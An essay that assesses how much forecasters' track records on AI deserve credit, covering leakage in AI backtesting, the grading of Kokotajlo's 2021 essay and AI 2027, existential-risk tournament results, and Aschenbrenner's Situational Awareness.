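Often there is no platform or survey forecast for the event that someone claims to have foreseen. A newer option is to give an AI forecaster only information from before the event and have it estimate how likely the event seemed. This would help, for instance, with a blogger whose 2022 predictions were so unusual that nobody else had estimated their probability.

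AI forecasters are now good enough for this to be worth trying. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance, compared with 20 in spring 2025. However, people held the top four places when everyone was ranked individually.

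In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, where people and AI systems forecast the same recent questions.

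This near parity covers ordinary questions that resolve within months, and AI progress seems harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Telling an AI to assume a fast-progress view doesn't help much, because the AI just raises all its estimates without working out what the view implies. An AI baseline may therefore underestimate AI progress, and someone who beats it may only have avoided a common mistake.

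### How the answer leaks in

An AI baseline can also be too high, because the model may already know what happened. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date only partly fixes this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only information from before 2023 removed 48% of that gap. Fischhoff's students had the same trouble when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

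Reading a model's explanation won't reliably reveal the problem. Li and colleagues found that nearly 99% of the explanations from models trained to reason at length mentioned nothing from after the date, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting an explanation into separate claims and dating each one. This can catch a leak stated in the explanation, but not knowledge that influenced the forecast without being mentioned.

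Some of the 52% may not be leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models questions that had all resolved after their training ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because models legitimately know more about the world around the time their training ended. A better test for leakage is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the date training ended, since background knowledge goes out of date gradually, while memorized answers end abruptly at that date. Another is to compare the model with one whose training ended earlier. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found only one clear sign of leakage in the leading models they examined.

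Even a little leakage can substantially distort a Brier score. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the probability without leakage to the true outcome. This shrinks the error to 1 − *w* times its original size. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). Moving halfway lowers the score by 75%.

Suppose we use a model to estimate how likely an AI gold at the 2025 Olympiad seemed in 2021. Without knowledge of the result, its estimate might be 8%, like Christiano's. If partial knowledge of the result raises the estimate to 54%, Yudkowsky's 16% will look badly pessimistic instead of better than average. This leakage can take credit away from people who earned it. Zhang and Stadie's formula also implies that the effect is largest for surprising events that received a lot of coverage, which are the ones people most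 like to say they predicted.

Letting the model search the web adds another risk. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues searched for evidence on about 390 resolved questions, with the search engines set to show only pages from before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. For example, the related stories listed beside a 2016 article included a report of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The report answered a question that forecasters had been asking since 2021.

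El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.24 with pages free of later information, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.11 with pages containing strong hints or the answer. They recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead. Forecasting companies already use snapshots of old data to rerun their systems on past events, according to Hindustan Times. But a snapshot only limits what a system can look up, and the model may still have learned the outcome in training.

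Even the choice of question can hint at the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that people who write questions after the event tend to ask about things that turned out to matter. If someone in 2026 asks a model whether an obscure company would become important by 2025, the model can guess that it did. The researcher should mix in questions about similar companies that failed, or draw the questions from a list written at the time.

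The safest AI baseline comes from a model whose training data and search archive both end before the prediction was made. *Hindcast* (2026) restricts search in a similar way, replaying old prediction-market questions while limiting a model to what it could have found on the date in question. But a model from 2022 forecasts much worse than today's best, and no useful model exists for predictions about AlphaGo in 2016. Predictions made now are simpler to handle, because anyone who publishes one about 2027 can get an AI's probability for the same event today and save it alongside their own. Hindustan Times reports that a human superforecast costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and takes ten minutes.

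## A worked case: from "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is well suited to trying out the whole procedure because he has twice published a detailed story about the next few years of AI, and people have graded both. The first, "What 2026 Looks Like", came out in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it year by year from 2022 to 2026, assuming at each step that what he had predicted for the earlier years had happened.

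Three of his predictions look good now. For 2023 he wrote, "Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so." He expected that by 2025 developers would care more about having models work longer before answering, and wrote, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." For 2026 he wrote, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned."

### Grading the 2021 essay

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024. He listed every statement he could reasonably treat as a prediction, 35 in all, and marked each one right, wrong or somewhere in between.

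| Year | Predictions graded | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The totals row in Spicer's table lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong, but his yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. He also reports an average score of 1.43 out of 2, while the yearly figures give 1.34. Kokotajlo scores 54% on the corrected figures if only full successes count, and 67% if a partial success counts as half. His accuracy fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024.

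These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. A vague statement such as "The hype is building" counts as much as a specific number. Spicer also had an AI model, o3-mini, grade the predictions for 2022 and 2023. Its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, and it graded a prediction that it had dated to 2030.

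A second human grader would also have changed some verdicts. One of the predictions that impressed Spicer most was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, told Kokotajlo that some bigger models had appeared that year. Spicer was also impressed by Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run by 2024, about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which matched Epoch AI's June 2024 estimate. Kokotajlo apparently added that figure after publication, when a reader remarked that the essay was mostly qualitative. A careful grader would look for an archived copy showing when he added it.

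### What Kokotajlo got wrong

Kokotajlo's biggest miss was propaganda. He expected AI-powered persuasion and censorship to become so effective that by 2026 the internet would have split into separate political territories. In his story, Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. He told Collier that he had basically missed this. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating discussion in favour of the left, and he assumed they would soon use AI to do it better, which would drive conservatives to build their own systems. Instead the companies became less interested in moderation, and some switched sides.

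He also said that AI propaganda might be as common as he had predicted without anyone realizing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. That may be true, but it wouldn't make his prediction about separate internets correct. His claims about the amount of propaganda are hard to grade because he never named a way to measure it.

Kokotajlo also wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. Spicer counted seven new factories between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo agrees that he overestimated how fast companies could build factories. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that chip factories were only one case, and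 that he had not expected self-driving cars or a visible effect on economic growth.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that useful AI agents would arrive around 2025, but he was wrong about how companies would train them. He expected them to train language models on games, especially Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then betray each other, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. An AI called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years before he expected, though it only matched people who didn't know they were playing against a machine. He also imagined assistants that would play video games with their users. He now says he should have roughly estimated the cost, because processing the images is expensive and few people would pay extra for such an assistant.

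He also underestimated some developments. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, but more than a billion do. He thought the excitement about AI would fade in 2024, which Spicer considered one of his worst predictions.

### How unusual were these predictions in 2021?

Spicer rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means that it was speculative but followed a trend. He then multiplied each prediction's correctness by its difficulty and got an average of 3.37. Dividing this by the average correctness score of 1.43 gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4. By Spicer's ratings, Kokotajlo's typical successful prediction fell between expert consensus and extending a trend. Every prediction that was plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

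Kokotajlo's own recollection fits this. After publishing AI 2027, he said the 2021 essay had seemed less wild to insiders than to everyone else, and that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it seemed about right. He thinks the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right subject when few others do and extrapolate in fairly basic ways.

A reader spent half an hour writing a rival list of predictions and posted it under the essay, which provides a useful baseline. The reader correctly predicted that in 2023 AI would pass the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam and Elon Musk would return to AI development. The reader also expected the best models to score only about 40% on the MATH test in 2024, but AI passed that level in 2022. Although Kokotajlo's essay was longer and more connected, other people who followed the field closely could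 evidently make good predictions too.

So he deserves a lot of credit compared with the public, most of whom had never used a language model, and less compared with researchers at the leading companies. Nobody can quantify either comparison, because hardly anyone else gave probabilities for the same events.

### Using the essay to introduce AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027 and then speeds up AI research until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. Its summary lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

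Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gave the 2021 predictions much more credit. The post, whose author had helped write and publicize the scenario, describes the 2021 essay and then says, "He got it all right." The next paragraph qualifies this by mentioning the propaganda and the wrong dates for Diplomacy and for American limits on chip exports, but it omits the chip shortage and the fading excitement. About six weeks earlier, Spicer had published his grades, which rated 16 of the 35 predictions as less than fully right.

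The team did warn in the post that they didn't expect to be as lucky again. When Collier asked Kokotajlo how far the essay should move her towards believing AI 2027, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that the new scenario extends fewer years ahead but contains more technological changes.

The published part of the essay also stops before the most dramatic events. Kokotajlo planned a chapter on 2027 but never finished it. In December 2022 he wrote that, in his draft, AI takes over in 2027. Since he didn't publish the draft, that prediction is missing from the record the launch post praised.

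### Measuring the pace of progress

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo used the many numerical predictions in AI 2027 to estimate how fast events were progressing compared with the scenario. For each quantity, they calculated the ratio of actual to predicted pace. A ratio of 1 means the quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as predicted.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI did so in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two and a half, so it happened at roughly 0.4 times the predicted pace. Even in this simple example, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 depending on which day in June you choose.

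A private company's valuation also tends to jump when it raises money, so the ratio can change sharply. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the AI 2027 team said that valuation had since come roughly back into line, and that the team's 80% score for company finances was an average of valuation and revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

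AI 2027 predicted that the top score on the software test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, but the figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 was 75%, and the median was 84%. When they grouped the predictions by subject first, so that computing power counted as one subject among several, they got figures between 58% and 66%.

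The forecasters had a good reason to group the predictions, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Grouping also made their scenario look less accurate, so they can't have chosen it to flatter themselves. Still, they could have removed any doubt by announcing the grouping rule when they published the scenario.

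One ratio depended on which version of their own forecast they used. When they published AI 2027, they shared a graph of how the length of coding tasks that AI can complete would grow. The graph mistakenly showed faster growth than their model implied for a scenario of that speed. AI was progressing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the correct curve, but 0.66 times when measured against the published graph.

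The figure to use is 1.04 for judging whether the model was good, and 0.66 for judging whether readers were well informed in April 2025, because the graph is what they saw. However, the 1.04 comes from a curve that AI 2027 chose from the model's many possible futures because it reached superhuman coding in March 2027. In an average of 15 equally weighted items, switching between the two figures changes the result by only about 2.5 percentage points.

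A revised starting point caused a bigger problem for "uplift", or how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose you think uplift is 1.3 today and predict 1.5 by next year. You later learn that it was really 1.1 and has now reached 1.34. It rose by 0.24, more than the 0.2 you predicted. But it is only 0.04 above your original starting figure, and dividing that by the predicted rise of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.2.

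Something like this happened to Lifland and Kokotajlo. After they published the scenario, METR ran an experiment in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The result persuaded Lifland and Kokotajlo that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. They gave the prediction a ratio of 17%, which they called "arguably" too harsh in a reply on their blog (AI Futures Project, 2026). The low ratio does reflect a mistake, but the mistake was more about uplift at the time than about the speed of progress.

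### The August update

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress had risen to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace by August. If the true figures were 65% at the end of 2025 and 75% in mid-August, about six months of the scenario's progress would have happened in the first nine months and about six and a half in the next seven and a half, so the pace in 2026 would have been almost 90% of the prediction.

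However, the authors had also changed the list. They dropped the predictions for test scores in mid-2025 and for computing power in late 2025, left out China's largest computing budget because they had too little data, and estimated uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. Dropping the test scores would tend to raise the average, because it removed the slow result on SWE-bench Verified. Without an August score for the old list, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress.

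Their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. A reader replied that this impression probably came from the sort of people they talk to. One author agreed that, other things being equal, people should trust the survey over his impressions.

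The same author suggested that they should perhaps have left out public attention, because AI doesn't improve any faster when more people notice it. This is sensible, since public attention belongs in a grade for the whole scenario but not in an estimate of when the next technical milestone will arrive. The authors would have a stronger case if they had excluded it before it turned out to be their worst prediction.

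They graded the story's descriptions separately. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they called the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. They had seen no sign that the Chinese government was merging the country's AI projects, as in the story. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the story's OpenBrain. In February they had noted that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas OpenBrain leads by three to nine months.

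In late November, the August grading was still the latest on the AI Futures Project blog. The next test will be the scenario's figures for the end of 2026, which include $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue had already reached about $65 billion in September, compared with $38 billion in the scenario for that month.

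### What other graders found

An early review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), judged that the scenario was only about a month behind at the end of September 2025, with every prediction for August essentially fulfilled. This was generous, since the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still only 81% at the end of the year. As another reader pointed out, a month is also a long delay for a forecast made four or five months ahead. It implies that progress was at around 80% of the predicted pace.

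In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The other 22 were "emerging" or not yet testable. The success rate is therefore 51% across all predictions, or 87% among those with a clear verdict. But according to the accompanying text, most predictions about AI's abilities are running behind, so some of those must be in the "emerging" category.

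The tracker's author found that risks were arriving sooner than the abilities expected to produce them. For example, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in April 2026, about a year before a comparable AI does so in the scenario. The author is not connected to the AI 2027 team but uses the team's grades as a reference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

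Forecasters at FutureSearch contributed to the original research for AI 2027 but doubted its dates from the start. They predicted superhuman coders around 2032, later than anyone else involved. In FutureSearch's review, *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one of them says that the scenario had felt far-fetched but that many details now seem "scarily close". He mentions the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, Mythos's hacking skills and Anthropic's decision not to release the model to the public.

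He admits it is hard to grade a story, and he mostly quotes passages that resemble the news. Some of the matches are loose. For example, the government in the scenario has individual "AI safety sympathizers" pushed out of an AI company. He compares this to the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist Anthropic, a different event that happened more than a year before the one in the scenario. His own forecast moved only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

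Todd compared AI 2027 with other forecasts and called it one of the most accurate, because nearly everyone else had expected slower progress. He took the pace of 70–90% from its authors, but the comparison doesn't depend heavily on the exact figure, because a forecast that was somewhat too fast can still be more accurate than one that was much too slow.

### Turning a pace into a date

The authors also use the pace to make new forecasts. They divide the number of months between publication and an event in the story by the pace. In the story, the shift from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other figures from the February and August gradings.

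| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The pace calculated in February ranged from 58% to 84% depending on which average was used, and that choice could change the predicted date of superintelligence by a year and a half.

The method assumes that the pace will stay the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt this, because they expect companies to add computing power and staff more slowly. In February, they allowed for this slowdown and moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method also assumes that the story gets the order of events right. Dividing by the pace will produce a date for superintelligence even if automated coding doesn't lead to it.

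The authors give the result little weight. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for automated coding earlier by only one month to reflect the 75% pace. He relied mainly on a model that uses three other trends: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers (coding uplift).

The forecast from the simplest version of the uplift method depends heavily on judgement. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once uplift reached 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift was only 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same method gives spring 2030.

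Kokotajlo was struck that all three trends gave nearly the same date and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the settings for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

### How the authors' dates moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have often changed their minds about when AGI will arrive. The table gives their medians, the dates by which each thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

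| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Older entries in the authors' list are less reliable. They inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 from the 30% chance he gave to machines matching humans by 2040. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may not be the same as AGI.

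The dates moved later during 2025 because progress seemed slower than in the scenario and the authors had corrected and replaced their forecasting model. In the spring of 2026, the dates moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that coding agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half.

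After seeing Anthropic's Opus 4.6, he also lowered his threshold for when AI could replace programmers, from completing tasks that take a person three years to completing tasks that take one year. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The new threshold may well be right, but it reflects a change of opinion about what automated coding requires, not a measurement of progress. In August he moved his median for AGI again, to November 2028.

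Lifland's dates have moved in the same directions but are still several years later. In April 2025 the team's model gave December 2028 for superhuman coding, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

### How AI 2027 became a prediction of 2027

The launch post for AI 2027 said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year for AGI, and that his median was 2028. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" case, which implies only about a 20% chance that AI would progress at least that quickly. Many people nevertheless came to believe that Kokotajlo and his colleagues had confidently predicted AGI, or even the end of humanity, for 2027.

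A forecaster's mode often comes before their median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 18% in 2028, and spreads the remaining 47% over many later years. Their median is 2028. Their mode is 2027, even though they see a 65% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

When the authors published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that they had postponed their prediction. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with later figures based on medians. The articles also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although they came from Lifland's more cautious settings. Together these errors made the change look like a delay of about seven years, from 2027 to 2034. Kokotajlo's median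 for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

Other outlets simplified the story as they retold it. *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, on the Croatian news site tportal, said in its headline that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027, but the article explained that 2027 was only the most likely date for fully automated coding. *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027*, on the Croatian site Bug, left out that explanation and said he had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027, though this doesn't happen until 2030 even in the scenario's worse ending.

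AI 2027's title made this mistake easy. Its authors kept the title after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because, according to the launch post, "it would be annoying to change". They later admitted that they hadn't reported their medians very prominently, and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

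## How far a record supports an expert's wider view of AI

People who cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay in support of AI 2027 are asking others to trust him about superintelligence because he was right about chatbots. They assume that someone who forecasts the next few years well can also forecast further ahead. Researchers have started to test that assumption and so far have found little support for it.

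### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on relevant subjects, forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. According to Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median forecast that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

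The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to four AI results.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
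| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect fast progress in language models, so the combined ratio is probably not much higher than the ratio for a single question.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that trends would continue.

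The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters said $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, but they were right only about AI. People who choose to study a technology may tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the AI experts were partly lucky that their technology was the one that advanced quickly.

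### Did accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

The organisers hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of risk by 2100 for any risk it examined. How well someone had forecast up to 2025 was therefore almost no help in predicting whether they were worried about AI.

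This finding is good evidence against a strong link between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk, but not against a weak one. The tournament's participants were nearly all good forecasters, so there were few differences in skill to detect, and 38 questions measure skill poorly. If 40% of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and low estimates of risk would show up as only about 0.13. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that large, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The scores also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, which may have hidden a link between accuracy on AI and views about AI.

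On the AI questions alone, the group that saw more risk did better. That is little reason to prefer its 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the two groups could agree completely about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone. The superforecasters' record doesn't lend much support to their lower figure either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that they earned that record mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and that there is limited evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects.

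*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, partly to help decide whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. It cites an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which AI experts and superforecasters both badly underestimated test scores. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. More tournaments would help show who learns from their mistakes, but the 2022 results suggest that we shouldn't yet expect them to help much in judging who is right about 2100.

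Another approach is to look for near-term questions on which the long-range disagreement depends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI did this together. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible.

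In odds, the worried group's forecast is 1 to 4 and the sceptics' is about 1 to 832, so moving a sceptic to 20% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. That is equivalent to nearly eight independent events, each twice as likely on the worried view as on the sceptical one.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1.

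### Why a record says so little about catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't help us decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to take the announcement more seriously. They think extinction caused by AI is just as unlike anything forecasters have been tested on.

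They add that normal scoring barely penalizes exaggerating tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster came out ahead on the Brier score.

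That number is so large mainly because the two people forecast different events, and luck in which events they get affects the results far more than the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event also had a true chance below 1%. An insurer could run that test, but it remains impossible for AI because there aren't a thousand comparable extinction risks from new technologies with known outcomes.

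Records can also make people who warn of rare disasters look worse than they are. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 2% chance each year and another gives it no chance. Even if the first person is right, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, in which case the second person will have the better Brier score. But by the odds rule, ten years without the disaster favour the second person by only 1.2 to 1.

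Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for rare or unique events are still useful, including for policy. (She worked for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts.) She can be right about this even if they are right about track records. Two people who give probabilities can see how much they disagree, although no record can show which of them is closer to the truth.

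### Crediting the parts of a view separately

Most views about AI combine claims about technology, economics and politics, and evidence for one claim may not be relevant to the others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland expected AGI within years, while Erdil argued that it was decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether test scores are a good guide to real progress, so a rapid rise in scores wouldn't necessarily show that Lifland was right.

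Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is easier to divide into parts than most forecasts because it gives so many numbers. Dubach (2026) explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner counted progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase. He expected the computing power used to train the best models to grow by half an order of magnitude, or about 3.2 times, each year. Better algorithms would add another half an order of magnitude a year, and further gains would come from "unhobbling", or helping a model use abilities it already has, such as by letting it reason step by step.

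| Part of his view | What he expected | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 3.2 times more each year | In mid-2025, leading models ranged from about a year behind to eight months ahead |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times more efficient each year | Improving, but nobody outside the companies can measure the rate well |
| Investment | About $300 billion in 2025 | Four companies alone planned about $320 billion, though not all of it for AI |
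| Revenue | $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | At most about $60 billion in March 2026 |
| Open models | They would fade | In mid-2026, about three to six months behind the best |
| AGI | Plausible by 2027 | Not settled |
| Government | A formal US project by 2027 or 2028 | Not settled |

The figures for 2025 come from an audit that compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with public data a year after he published them. He did well on investment and chip production. His forecast for the largest single group of chips was too high. His trend implied about 300,000 chips, but the biggest known training runs used 100,000 to 150,000.

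The audit overstated the public evidence for Aschenbrenner's figure for algorithmic progress, 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. It estimated that public techniques had made training 3.5 to 10 times more efficient since GPT-4, and converted this to 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which fits his figure. But the conversion assumed that 15 months had passed since GPT-4 came out, when 27 had. Over 27 months, the same gains amount to only 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner could still be right, because companies keep many of their best techniques secret, but the public evidence doesn't confirm his figure.

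The claim about open models, which anyone can download, is the most disputed. Aschenbrenner expected them to fade as American companies kept their methods secret. A mid-2026 scorecard, for which the AI model Claude did much of the research and drafting, listed this as his clearest mistake. An earlier evaluation, also mostly Claude's work, listed revenue instead. Neither label means much. If he meant only that the very best models would stay private, he was right. But he also wanted the United States to guard its models like military secrets, and that policy achieves much less if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later.

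His geopolitical claims are even harder to grade. Readers of the earlier evaluation noted that Chinese AI companies had become much more competitive, as he might have expected. But these readers saw little sign of a Chinese state effort to reach AGI quickly, and the government had discouraged companies from importing Nvidia's chips.

Someone impressed by Aschenbrenner's investment forecast should therefore trust him more about next year's investment and perhaps about electricity demand. That forecast is little reason to trust his prediction that governments will take control of AI. Suppose his full scenario requires investment to keep growing, AGI to follow by 2027 and the US government to take over. If a reader assigns these steps probabilities of 60%, 30% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has a 7% chance. Raising the first probability to 90% because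 of his record increases the scenario's chance to only 11%.

### Should anyone defer to Yudkowsky?

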